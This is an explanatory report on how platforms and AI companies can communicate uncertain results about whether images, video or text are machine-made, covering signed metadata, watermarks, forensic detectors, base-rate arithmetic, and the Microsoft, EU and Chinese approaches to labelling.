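# Communicating uncertainty about whether content is machine-made

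## Why a check for machine origin is often uncertain

An AI label is a notice telling viewers that AI produced or altered a picture, recording or text. Social platforms attach these labels to posts, and some companies that sell image generators run public pages where anyone can upload a file and check it. Legislators have begun to require both labels and checks, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, lists several of the laws. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to look for such marks and show users the result.

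People are bad at telling AI content from human work. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies in which people tried to do so. Seventeen found no convincing evidence that people did better than chance, and six found that they did. Labels therefore normally rest on technical checks, which often find evidence that falls short of proof. People who design labels disagree about how to handle such evidence. Some would show only near-certain results, some would give a degree of confidence in words or numbers, and others would state the kind of evidence the check found.

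*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of AI images that circulated online, includes a photograph from China that illustrates the difficulty. The picture, taken from a report by the outlet Dazhong News, had been submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone. An AI edit had removed two parked vehicles and left most of the remaining scene as the camera recorded it. The false part of the picture is small, but the whole claim depends on it. If a user posts the edited version on a platform that does not have the original, the platform can attach a firm label ("Made with AI"), a hedged label ("Possibly altered with AI") or no label.

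### Signed metadata, watermarks and forensic detectors

The platform can look for a record attached to the file, for a signal hidden in the content, or for traces of generation in the content itself.

Provenance is the record of where content came from and how it changed afterwards. Signed metadata is provenance information that travels with a file under a cryptographic signature. The main standard comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users see it as Content Credentials. When a camera, editing program or generator saves a file, it writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about the tool, the time and any edits. It also computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and signs the whole with a secret key. Checking software later recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on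 a list of trusted certificates. If everything matches, the file and the statements are unchanged since the signer signed them.

Young and colleagues stress that believing those statements depends on trusting the signer. They describe an attacker who takes a screen capture of an AI image, signs it with a certificate stolen from someone's device and adds the statement that a camera took it. On an ordinary PC, the owner can also tamper with the program that writes the manifest. The most common failure, though, is that the record gets lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as ordinary causes. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no provenance result until the standard is more widespread.

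A watermark is an imperceptible signal that a generator builds into its output so that software can recognise the output later. By Google's own count, its watermark, SynthID, is on more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*), and OpenAI now adds it to its images too. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how one neural network, the encoder, slightly changes a finished image and another, the decoder, looks for the pattern of those changes. Because the signal sits in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. The designers still have to decide how strong a trace counts as a mark and when the decoder should abstain. When Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems, they set each one so that it wrongly reported a mark in 0.1% of unmarked images.

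Finding a watermark is strong evidence that an item is machine-made. In July 2026 a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely until fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID mark in it, as eWeek reported in *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Finding no mark establishes much less, because many open-source models don't add one, and OpenAI's help page on provenance notes that compression, cropping or noise can wear a mark away. OpenAI's tool therefore gives no definite conclusion when it finds no mark. Gowal and colleagues also list deliberate removal and forgery among the threats, and concede that perfect security is impossible.

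The services built around a decoder can also fail. In *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) reports that Google's Gemini chatbot returned contradictory SynthID results for the same video file. Google's Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a standalone SynthID detector on 7 October. Two weeks later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had classed five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. The detector may still have been right, since photo apps can apply AI touch-ups without the user's knowledge, as Young and colleagues point out. But Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests that the result or its wording was too strong.

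A forensic detector is software that judges origin from the content itself. Developers train it on large sets of photographs and generated images until it can separate them. Some people now ask a general-purpose AI model that accepts images instead of using a specialised tool. Forensic detection is the only method that still works when the maker of an item left no mark, so it is the main defence against people who use open models and want to avoid detection. A detector measures whether a picture looks more like the generated images in its training set than like the photographs, so it can misjudge images from a new generator or unusual photographs. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, a detector company, told NewsGuard, a firm that rates the reliability of news sites, that resizing, compression, odd lighting, high contrast and blur can lead to false alarms on real images, and that news pictures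 from conflict zones often have several of these features.

The fire-hazard photograph has probably lost its metadata by the time it reaches the platform, and it has a watermark only if the editor used a tool that adds one. That leaves the forensic detector, and such detectors are known to struggle with small edits. Yu and colleagues compared edited pictures with their originals and found local changes that most detectors missed, even when the detectors correctly classified the original as real.

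### Error rates, base rates and scores

A check can wrongly flag a human-made item as machine-made (a false positive) or miss a machine-made item (a false negative). Developers usually publish the rates of both errors or combine them into one accuracy figure. But a platform about to label a post needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of machine-made items in the whole pool.

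A detector might catch 95% of machine-made posts and wrongly flag 5% of human-made ones. In a pool of 100 machine-made posts and 900 human-made posts, it would flag 95 machine-made posts and 45 human-made ones. So 95 of its 140 flags, or about 68%, would be correct. The table shows results for the same detector in pools with other shares of machine-made posts.

| Machine-made posts in 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
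|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

In every row the detector classifies 95% of posts correctly. As machine-made posts become rarer, a smaller share of its flags are right, because there are more human-made posts for it to flag by mistake. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of machine-made items that the detector flags and f its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f). When b is small, f matters far more than s.

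This is why a watermark can support a firmer statement than a forensic detector that catches many more fakes. If a decoder wrongly reports a mark in 0.1% of unmarked items, and only half of the machine-made posts carry a mark it can still read, then in 1,000 posts with 10 machine-made ones, it flags five correctly and about one wrongly. Roughly five in six of its flags are right, compared with one in six for the detector in the bottom row. But Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to end up checking most of what people share on the web, and at that error rate a billion unmarked images would produce a million wrong flags.

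The same arithmetic shows why a detector's score is not the chance that an item is machine-made. Many detectors return a number between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.95 does not necessarily mean "95% likely to be AI". Scores are calibrated as probabilities when about 95% of all items scored 0.95 are machine-made, and likewise for other scores. Suppose a developer has achieved this on a test set in which half the items are machine-made. The odds were even before the check, so a score of 0.95 means that the evidence multiplied them by 19. If an image gets the same score in a feed where one item in 100 is machine-made, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. The score was calibrated for a different pool, and a platform seldom knows the base rate of its own pool precisely, since the rate presumably varies with the topic, the account and the day's news.

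Not every detector returns a number that looks like a probability. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), a study of images from the social network X, used three specialised detectors. One gives a probability, another a single score that can be positive or negative, and the third a verbal grade such as "moderate evidence". Converting these results into a common label requires an assumption about the pool of content being checked.

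### How accurate current detectors are

The most favourable recent figure comes from Microsoft, where Young and colleagues speculate, based on in-house tests, that the company's own detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on images and videos from known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. But a deceiver may use an unfamiliar model and has good reason to disguise the output. The same report cites research that found precision below 70% for off-the-shelf image detectors on difficult test sets. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on how many of the test images were generated. Vendors' own claims are harder to interpret. ScamAI states on its website that its model generally reaches 95.3% detection accuracy, but that this varies with the type of media and the attack.

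Two large tests from 2026 used images that had circulated publicly. Yu and colleagues ran 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 photographs of similar subjects. *The Synthetic Media Shift* used about 21,700 images from X that had Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. Half were AI-generated, and half were real pictures with misleading captions. The last column below applies the earlier formula to the measured rates, assuming one item in ten is machine-made.

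| Test and system | Machine-made images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Right flags at a base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: average of ten visual detectors | 28% | 12% | 21% |
| Yu and colleagues: average of eight general-purpose models | 52% | 6% | 51% |
| Yu and colleagues: Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best overall | 60% | 1.6% | 81% |
| Yu and colleagues: B-Free, a visual detector | 36% | 3% | 56% |
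| *The Synthetic Media Shift*: B-Free | 53% | 28% | 17% |
| *The Synthetic Media Shift*: GPT-5-mini | 55% | 15% | 29% |

Even the strongest system missed four fakes in ten. The specialised tools did much worse on circulating images than on older test collections. One visual detector averaged 95% on eight older collections and 61% on the circulating images. Guessing would score 50% on either. Changing the cut-off would not have fixed this, because all ten visual detectors also became worse at ranking fakes above photographs. A high score was therefore weaker evidence of a fake than it had been on the older collections.

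B-Free's false positive rate is 3% in one test and 28% in the other. The most likely reason is the choice of real pictures. Yu and colleagues used photographs with credits and editorial records, while the pictures from X had already passed through a social network, where resizing and compression are routine. Some of them may also contain edits that the note-writers missed. Training data also affects the results. *SSAFE* (2026) trained one detection method on four different image collections and tested each version on recent smartphone and stock photographs. The best version correctly classified 98.3% of the photographs as real, and the worst only 29.7%. The worst version also caught every test image from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 generator, so a test on that generator's images alone would not have revealed its false positives.

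Detectors also become less accurate as newer image generators appear. *The Synthetic Media Shift* found that the detector RINE caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but 39% of those from late 2025. The false positive rates of all six systems stayed fairly steady, so the main effect of newer generators was more missed fakes. General-purpose models declined less and had the best results in both studies, but part of their lead comes from information outside the picture. One model correctly flagged a fake image of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had the information that the sign survived the wildfire. These models also use surrounding text. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 images out of the posts or collages that contained them, the share that GPT-5.6-sol caught fell from 62% to 34%.

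The study by Yu and colleagues includes a fake only if somebody had already documented its origin, so it may not represent an ordinary feed, where nobody investigates most machine-made pictures. Detectors do worse against adversaries. Young and colleagues cite research in which sophisticated attacks reduced the share of deepfakes caught to below 70%, and to below 30% for some detectors. They also point out that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes can do more harm.

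### What a percentage can refer to

A label of "70% AI" can mean at least three things. It may be the chance that the item is machine-made. It may be the share of the item that is machine-made, which is what some text-checking tools report. A result of 30% on a student's essay can mean that the software attributes about a third of the text to a machine, but a teacher can easily read it as a 30% chance that the student used one. Or the figure may describe how reliable the check is, as ScamAI's 95.3% does, based on the tool's past performance on some collection of files and not on the file being checked.

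These quantities differ widely for the fire-hazard photograph. Once a reporter has found the original, the chance that AI altered the picture is close to 100%, but the altered share of the frame is small, and a forensic detector's verdict on such an edit deserves little trust. A label with a very high number and a label with a very low one could both be accurate if they refer to different quantities.

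A watermark check that reports only that content was "made or edited" with AI also leaves unclear how much of it AI changed. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) describes a display that gives the user some idea of extent by highlighting the parts of an image or recording most likely to carry the mark. Young and colleagues show how a hostile user could exploit a check without this information, by using an AI tool to make one trivial change to a genuine photograph and letting the tool add its watermark and signed record. A checking service that reads only the watermark may then present the photograph as AI-generated, and anyone embarrassed by the photograph can cite that result. The signed record would reveal the small edit if the service used it to show which region had changed.

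### Origin and truth

None of these checks can establish whether the event a picture seems to show really happened. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* examines a picture that people shared as showing a march on 16 May 2026. It carried a SynthID mark, so Google's AI tools had made or edited it. But it had been online since at least February, which was enough to prove that it didn't show the march without any AI check. The February date also ruled out other users' claim that it showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May.

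An image's origin also doesn't show whether the claim made with it is true. When Yu and colleagues built their collection, they had to separate fabricated images from genuine photographs with a wrong date or place attached, because a real photograph can support a false story. Even a perfect detector would leave such a photograph without an AI label. The collection also contains generated pictures from commercial campaigns whose makers disclosed how they had made them. An AI label on one of those is correct, but it gives the viewer no reason to suspect a lie.

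## The case for showing the public only firm results

A company that checks whether content is machine-made can show the public only those labels and check results that are close to certain, and show the rest to people trained to weigh doubtful evidence. Young and colleagues argue for this policy in their Microsoft report. They worked through what a checking tool could find after a file had suffered ordinary damage or deliberate attack, and considered which of those findings a company could safely show the public.

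### Which results count as firm

The model assumes good conditions. A company generates an image in its own data centre, signs it there and protects it with a manifest, a watermark that carries an ID number, and a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content. Unlike the hash in a manifest, it usually stays the same after compression or a small edit, so it can be used to find near-copies. The company also stores the manifest in a database, where either the ID or the fingerprint can be used to find it.

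Somebody later submits a copy to the company's checking tool. The tool looks for a manifest in the file, then the watermark, then a fingerprint match. The manifest may match the file, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible outcomes, including a technical failure and a link to a stored manifest that doesn't fit the file. That makes 75 possible combinations, of which Young and colleagues list 60. They sort these into five result states and grade their confidence in each combination. The counts below come from their appendix.

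| Result state | What the tool has found | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media validates | An intact manifest on an exact copy of the signed file | 16 | High |
| Match | An exact copy whose own manifest is missing or wrong | 4 | High |
| Possible match | A fingerprint match that a person would have to review | 8 | Low (2) or lowest (6) |
| Media modified | Signs that the file has changed since signing | 10 | Low (5) or lowest (5) |
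| Indeterminate | Missing or conflicting evidence | 22 | Low (3), lowest (7) or "cannot be asserted" (12) |

The 20 high-confidence combinations fall into two scenarios. In one, the manifest is still attached, a trusted signer has signed it, and its hash matches the one the tool computes from the file. Sixteen combinations fit this scenario because the tool can stop there even if the watermark is missing or the fingerprint search fails.

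In the other scenario, someone has removed the manifest or replaced it with a false one but left the picture unchanged. The tool reads the ID in the watermark, fetches the original manifest from the database and compares its hash with the picture's. If they match, the picture is an exact copy of the one the company signed. The watermark alone couldn't establish this, because it is designed to survive changes to the picture.

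High confidence in a result doesn't mean that the signer's statements are true. Young and colleagues vouch for those statements only when the content is both generated and signed in a secure data centre. An ordinary offline camera can't offer that assurance, but they would still have tools display its valid records, perhaps with a warning if the signing was done at a low level of security. So even this policy produces firm results of different strengths, and they acknowledge that there is no guidance yet on how to show the difference.

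If someone saves the generated image at a smaller size and the manifest drops off, the tool still finds the watermark, and the ID leads to the stored manifest, but the hash no longer matches. This is good evidence that the picture comes from one the company generated, but it doesn't show whether someone merely shrank it or replaced a face. A fingerprint match wouldn't distinguish these cases, because a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint. Young and colleagues give this result low confidence and advise against showing it to people who might trust it too much.

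That grade describes how well the tool can reconstruct the file's history, not how likely it is that AI was involved. A detected watermark is strong evidence of AI involvement even when the hash fails. OpenAI accordingly treats a watermark as enough for its public image checker, which tells users when it finds a SynthID mark from the company's own tools. Microsoft and OpenAI would both withhold firm conclusions from the public when the evidence is poor, but they differ on what has to be certain first. The fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell, for example, had spread widely by the time fact-checkers found its watermark, so its hash had probably changed. Under Microsoft's advice, the fact-checkers could still have used the mark, but an ordinary user who checked the picture would have learned nothing.

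### Why withhold the weaker results

Young and colleagues suggest that companies "consider displaying only high-confidence results to the public", with validated manifests as the default on social platforms and in companies' own public checkers. A company that shows weaker results should clearly separate them from the firm ones. Forensic investigators would have access to the weaker signals. Journalists and civil society groups might too, because they tend to use a tool's output as one part of a longer inquiry and so are less likely to over-rely on it. The report concedes that each company has to choose between showing more results and showing only the more reliable ones.

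The main reason for the advice is that ordinary users may mistake a weak result for a firm one. Someone who uploads a picture to a checker usually wants a yes or a no, and may have no other evidence. The prediction is plausible, but the report contains no experiment on it, and Young and colleagues leave studies of how people use these displays to later work.

Young and colleagues make a stronger case when they describe how attackers could exploit weak results. Cameras commonly write unsigned metadata, such as the date and time of a photograph, which anyone can change. An attacker can alter the date to make a current event look old or an old disaster look current. A tool that reads only signed records and watermarks ignores the false date, but a tool that displays whatever it finds shows it to the public. Young and colleagues worry that legislation will push companies towards the second kind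 of tool. California's law covers provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, and some of those standards allow unsigned metadata.

Showing only firm results works less well when someone runs a trivial AI edit on a genuine photograph to make it look synthetic. The signed record of the edit is valid, but a platform that reduced it to a "Made with AI" label would be showing a high-confidence result that still misled people. Details of the edit protect against this, so Young and colleagues would have a checker show a thumbnail of the original as well as the changed region.

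Attackers can abuse forensic detectors in a similar way. Someone who wants to discredit a real image can generate a close imitation, run it through a detector that correctly labels it synthetic, and cite that result against the original. Young and colleagues regard a digital signature on the original as the only trustworthy protection against such claims. Withholding detector results from the public would make the trick harder, though anyone can still use a commercial detector. Detailed scores can also help people evade detection.

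The remaining reason is that a detector's errors do more damage as people trust it more. Young and colleagues call this a paradox and are most concerned about missed fakes. If a detector has a reputation for catching nearly everything, people will take "no AI found" to mean the content is real, even when the detector has missed a fake.

By this argument, each error a better detector makes may do more harm, but total harm could still fall because it makes fewer errors. Suppose a detector misses 40 fakes in 100 and one viewer in ten believes its all-clear. On average, a viewer is then fooled by 4 fakes in 100. If a better detector misses only 5 but nine viewers in ten believe it, the average rises slightly, to 4.5. If trust rose less sharply, the better detector would fool viewers less often, and the report gives no figures for how trust changes. A deceiver can also choose which fake to release,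 so the fakes a detector misses may be the ones that matter most.

The paradox is a strong reason not to publish an all-clear but a weaker reason to suppress a warning such as "Possibly altered with AI", since a platform could show the warning and never issue an all-clear. A false warning from a trusted detector can still hurt the person who took the photograph, though the hedged wording might reduce that harm. Much of the disagreement between supporters of this policy and supporters of hedged labels is therefore about whether people notice the hedge.

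### How the EU Code of Practice dropped confidence scores

The independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice initially asked for the opposite of what Microsoft recommends. The code sets out how to comply with the marking rule in Article 50 of the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means and may face greater scrutiny, according to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026).

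*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) proposed that each provider offer a free tool that lets users "verify with confidence scores whether content has been generated or manipulated" by the provider's system. It would also have required companies that supplied models for others to build on to develop forensic detectors.

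The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which the same experts issued in March, loosened the requirement. Providers would have to give "an indication of the confidence in the correctness of the detection results", and only as far as technically feasible. A word or a coloured bar might have satisfied that. The draft also made forensic detection optional.

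The European Commission published the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June 2026. Its rules on detection results no longer call for any indication of confidence. Results must be clear and easy to understand and, as far as possible, name the technique behind them. Providers may add details, such as how much of the content AI changed or where. For detailed results, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage "tiered access to avoid overwhelming end-users with possibly confusing information".

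The Code defines "will" as marking a duty, "encouraged" as marking a recommendation that providers are free to ignore, and "may" as marking an option. The rules on expert access use "may" for limiting access and "will" for protecting the experts. Providers must watermark free-form text (text outside a file that could hold metadata) if it is longer than 200 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. These watermarks can be unreliable, so providers "may restrict access" to the checks that read them, to the extent that these checks "may produce misleading or low-confidence results".

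A provider that uses this option must grant access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations. It must also lift the restriction once more reliable methods become the state of the art. The Code extends a similar option to forensic detectors, which Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider "mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements.

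The other checks are open by default. If the general public may see a system's output, they must also be able to use the provider's detection tool. These rules don't stop a provider from publishing a confidence score or opening its weakest checks to everyone. The Code permits Microsoft's approach for two kinds of doubtful result. It governs AI providers' detection tools, not what a social platform prints under a post.

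The two changes are probably connected. A confidence indication is most useful for text watermarks and forensic detectors, and there was less reason to require one once the drafters let providers withhold those tools' results from the public.

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026) dates the Code's adoption to 9 July, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of that month. One signatory is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a free public checker for the signed metadata in files. Only eligible organisations and some business customers that need to check their own output can use its text watermark detection, although the company plans to widen access. OpenAI also limits text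 checks to organisations that it approves case by case.

Both companies' limits keep the public from misreading a weak signal, and Anthropic gives an example of how that could happen. When people use Claude to proofread or translate their own writing, the result can carry Claude's watermark even though the ideas and most of the words are theirs. A student might hand in an essay that Claude corrected, and a teacher might take the watermark as proof of cheating.

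Restricted access doesn't remove this risk, because educational organisations can also apply for it. A school could hold a result that the student can't reproduce. The Code would help here because it requires providers to let users of a detection tool download a signed copy of the result, which the school could then share.

### What the public loses

The most obvious drawback is that most files will get no result until signed metadata is much more common. Twenty of the 60 combinations are firm, but that count doesn't show how often each combination occurs. Even a carefully marked image can lose its firm result when someone posts it, because uploading often strips the manifest and changes the hash. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms preserve the details of the original manifest and consider adding a new signed record whenever they transform an upload. Without such steps, a platform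 that shows only firm results would leave many properly marked images unlabelled.

The remaining labels apply mainly to content from people who co-operate. Detectors are the main defence against fakes from open models that add no marks, so under Microsoft's advice the public would rarely see the only evidence available against the most deliberate fakes. The edited fire-hazard photograph would probably appear in a feed without a label, even if the platform's detector had flagged it.

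The effect of withholding uncertain results depends on how accurate they are. In the tests described earlier, if one item in ten were machine-made, about four in five flags from the best general-purpose model would be right, compared with about one in six from one specialised detector on pictures from X. Withholding flags as unreliable as the detector's protects many photographers from false accusations, but withholding the model's flags deprives viewers of warnings that are usually correct.

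Showing only firm results also disadvantages people who record real events without secure equipment. Signing in a secure data centre needs a connection, which a witness to an atrocity may not have, and few cheap cameras contain the protected hardware that would make offline signing trustworthy. Such a recording would get no provenance result, and neither would a fake whose maker had stripped its marks. Young and colleagues recognise that people could dismiss legitimate footage for this reason. They expect the problem to grow because viewers who are used to seeing provenance may become more sceptical of anything without it. Their remedies include secure capture on more devices, better media literacy and research on how to display provenance.

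Young and colleagues also concede that if viewers do become more sceptical, checking tools may need to show "provenance cannot be asserted" results as well, and people may need contextual or forensic evidence to judge the footage. Viewers would then know that the tool had checked the file and reached no conclusion, and wouldn't have to guess what a missing label meant. But the public would again see uncertain results, on a very large number of files. A witness's phone video would carry the same notice as a fake whose provenance data had been stripped. They leave the question of how people respond when only some of the content they see has provenance to future research.

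## The case for showing degrees of confidence

A forensic detector returns a score, and a platform that uses only firm labels must pick a cut-off to turn that score into a yes or no. Hedged and graded labels can keep information that this conversion discards. With firm labels, two pictures get the same wording even if one scored barely above the cut-off and the other far above it, and a picture just below the cut-off gets no label. A firm label also hides doubt that the platform knows about. Janga and Zhan (2026) point out in *How Short Is Too Short?*, a study of AI-text detectors, that a user who sees a confident label can't tell that it is based on only a few words.

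Whoever sets the cut-off also decides how much risk of each error is acceptable. The acceptable risk depends on what the viewer is about to do, which the platform doesn't know.

### One result, two decisions

Suppose a detector gives a picture of a flooded street a 70% chance of being machine-made, and the figure is calibrated for pictures of this kind. A news editor who received the picture from a stranger has to decide whether to print it. If the picture is fake, printing it would mean running a correction and losing some readers' trust, which the editor counts as 20 units of harm. Holding back a genuine picture does one unit of harm, because the paper can send a photographer. Another person sees the same picture in a feed just before driving home along that street. For the driver, a needless detour is one unit of harm, and an hour stuck at a closed road is four.

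| Choice | Harm if machine-made (70%) | Harm if genuine (30%) | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor prints the picture | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Editor holds it back | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Reader believes it and takes the detour | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Reader dismisses it and drives on | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |

The editor should treat the picture as a fake, and the reader should act as if the flood is real, even though both accept that the picture is probably machine-made. Let T be the harm of trusting a machine-made item, D the harm of dismissing a genuine one, and p the chance that the item is machine-made. The average harm is pT from trusting the item and (1 − p)D from dismissing it, so dismissing it is better when p is above D / (D + T). That threshold is about 5% for the editor and 80% for the reader.

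No single cut-off serves both the reader and the editor. If the platform labels everything above 50%, the reader sees "Made with AI" and drives on. If it labels only results above 99%, an editor who relies on labels gets no warning about a picture that is probably fake. If the platform showed the percentage itself, each could choose correctly.

A grade has no advantage when a result is above 80% or below 5%, because the editor and the reader would then do the same thing. How much it adds therefore depends on how many results fall in between. The Microsoft proposal by Young and colleagues could also handle this case without a public grade. The editor would have access to weak signals, while the reader would see no label, believe the picture and take the detour. But members of the public differ too. Someone the post asks for a donation could give through an established charity instead, so that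 person should distrust the picture at a much lower probability than the driver should. Giving experts access to weak signals doesn't help the donor.

A stronger objection is that the calculation counts only harm to the person reading the label. Wrongly labelling a genuine photograph as machine-made also harms the photographer, whatever the reader decides. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of AI-text detection, applies similar reasoning to teachers grading essays and judges of book prizes. It treats a false accusation as far worse than a missed AI text and concludes that a serious detector needs a false positive rate close to zero. On that reasoning, the tool's maker should set a strict cut-off for everyone, because the people who read a result aren't the ones harmed by a false accusation.

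### China's three labels

Chinese rules have required social platforms to grade their AI labels since 1 September 2025. The official text is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the notice that issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. Article 6 sets a test for each grade:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
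| The file's metadata clearly marks the item as generated | The item *is* (属于) generated content |
| No such metadata, but the user has declared the item to be generated | The item *may be* (可能为) generated content |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation | The item is *suspected* (疑似) of being generated content |

English summaries disagree about who the "user" in the middle row is. Inside Privacy (2025), a law-firm blog, describes a case where "the user reports the content as AI-generated", which could mean a complaint from any viewer. The official text suggests it is the uploader. Article 6 also requires platforms to remind users to declare whether the content they publish is generated, and Article 10 uses the same verb, 声明, for the duty of people who publish such content. The English translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated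 Synthetic Content* (2025) translates the verb as "assert". OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis from the Oxford China Policy Lab, also treats this grade as the uploader's disclosure.

Read as a scale of probability, the three grades are in a strange order. Few people have a reason to claim falsely that they used AI, although fear of penalties may lead some to declare trivial edits. An item whose uploader declares AI use is therefore very likely to be machine-made, yet viewers learn only that it may be. A picture with "AI-generated" printed in its corner counts as merely suspected if its metadata has gone and the uploader stays silent. The firm grade depends on metadata, which is easy to write, although the Measures forbid forging labels. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025),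 the mandatory standard that accompanies the Measures, reserves a field for a provider's signature but doesn't require one.

The grades rank three kinds of evidence, with a record made at the source first, the uploader's word second, and the platform's own inference last. Inference should rank last because it may wrongly flag original work, as Zhang Jiyu, a law professor at Renmin University, said in CGTN's *China enforces new rules on labeling AI-generated content*. Zhang said that a platform relying on algorithms alone should label content only as suspected, and that creators need safeguards.

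Neither the Measures nor the standard sets the score at which traces are strong enough for the label "suspected". OCPL found no binding requirement for how accurately platforms must detect AI content, only vague guidance. One platform could therefore use the label at a score of 0.6 and another at 0.95. Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at the Cyberspace Administration, wrote in February 2026 that major platforms had put prominent notices on more than 220 million items. His article, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, doesn't break this total down by grade or report how often the "suspected" label was correct.

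The grade also stays with the file, because a platform that grades an item has to record the grade in the metadata. Under the standard, a field called Label holds 1 for generated content, 2 for possible and 3 for suspected. If someone downloads a video marked 3 and posts it elsewhere, the next platform can see that the first one suspected it was generated. The Measures reserve the firm notice for metadata that clearly marks an item as generated, so the second platform should presumably also label the video as suspected, but neither document says so. A hasty machine judgement could therefore stay with an artist's work as it moves from site to site.

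Platforms choose the wording on screen. The standard's examples of visible labels all use unhedged phrases such as "AI-generated". Qian reports a hedged label in *Prove You're Human*, where the social network Xiaohongshu (Rednote) flagged a commissioned illustration as "may contain AI". The flag evidently came from the platform's own check, for which the Measures prescribe "suspected". Qian gives the label in English, so translation may have obscured the difference between the two hedges. Even so, "contain" changes the claim, because a picture that may contain AI could be entirely generated or have one retouched corner.

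The hedged label gave the illustrator, who works as Shuixing, little protection. The platform's software and its human reviewers both struggled to reach a verdict. In October 2025 Shuixing made a bet with another illustrator, and the two drew live on camera to prove that they didn't need AI. Shuixing finished a full illustration, but the accuser was unconvinced and the dispute was never settled. Illustrators had been accusing one another since 2022, so the label was not the only cause, but complaints about such flags are common. OCPL found many obvious AI videos without labels in June 2026, so platforms were still making both kinds of error despite the grades.

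### What SynthID tools report

Google's watermark checks have a result between yes and no, but it isn't a probability. *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the Gemini app, lists three results. If Gemini finds a SynthID watermark, Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. If it finds none, the page says that Google's AI did not create or edit the image or video, though another company's system might have. The third result is that the origin is unclear, for which the page gives two common reasons. Very simple or abstract content may have too little detail to hold a watermark, and an AI edit may have been too small to leave a detectable one.

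Gemini has sometimes given contradictory answers about the same file, but the unclear result is a sensible category because it comes with a reason. If someone had used a Google tool to remove the vehicles from the fire-hazard photograph, "Likely too small an edit" would be much more useful to a viewer than "50% AI", because the viewer would learn that the check is weak on the kind of change that matters here.

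The wording for a missing mark is too strong, because alterations can wear a mark away, as Google acknowledges on the same page. An intermediate phrase would be more accurate.

Google also reports partial results. For a video, Gemini names the portions where it found the mark and warns that the mark may not cover all of each portion. The portal that Kohli announced in 2025 highlights the parts of a file "most likely" to be watermarked. That phrase only means more likely than the other parts of the same file, but a user could easily take it for confidence about the whole file.

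### The bands of text detectors

In January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier with a finer scale. It labeled a passage "very unlikely", "unlikely", "unclear", "possibly" or "likely" AI-generated. The company also published how often the classifier gave each label on a "challenge set" of English texts. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formula for base rates to those figures.

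| Verdict on AI origin | Human texts that got it | AI texts that got it | Chance of AI in an even mix | Chance of AI if one text in ten is AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 15% | 10% | 40% | 7% |
| Unclear | 50% | 34% | 40% | 7% |
| Possibly | 21% | 28% | 57% | 13% |
| Likely | 9% | 26% | 74% | 24% |

OpenAI's classifier gave its top rating, "likely" AI-written, to only 26% of AI texts and to 9% of human ones. A passage had to score above 0.98 to be rated "likely", yet in an even mix of AI and human texts, about three in four such passages were AI-written. If one essay in ten were AI-written, about three in four of the essays rated "likely" would be human work. "Unlikely" and "unclear" meant almost the same thing, since texts with either rating were nearly equally likely to be AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low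 accuracy. The five ratings suggested more precision than the scores could support, although a plain yes or no from the same software would have been worse.

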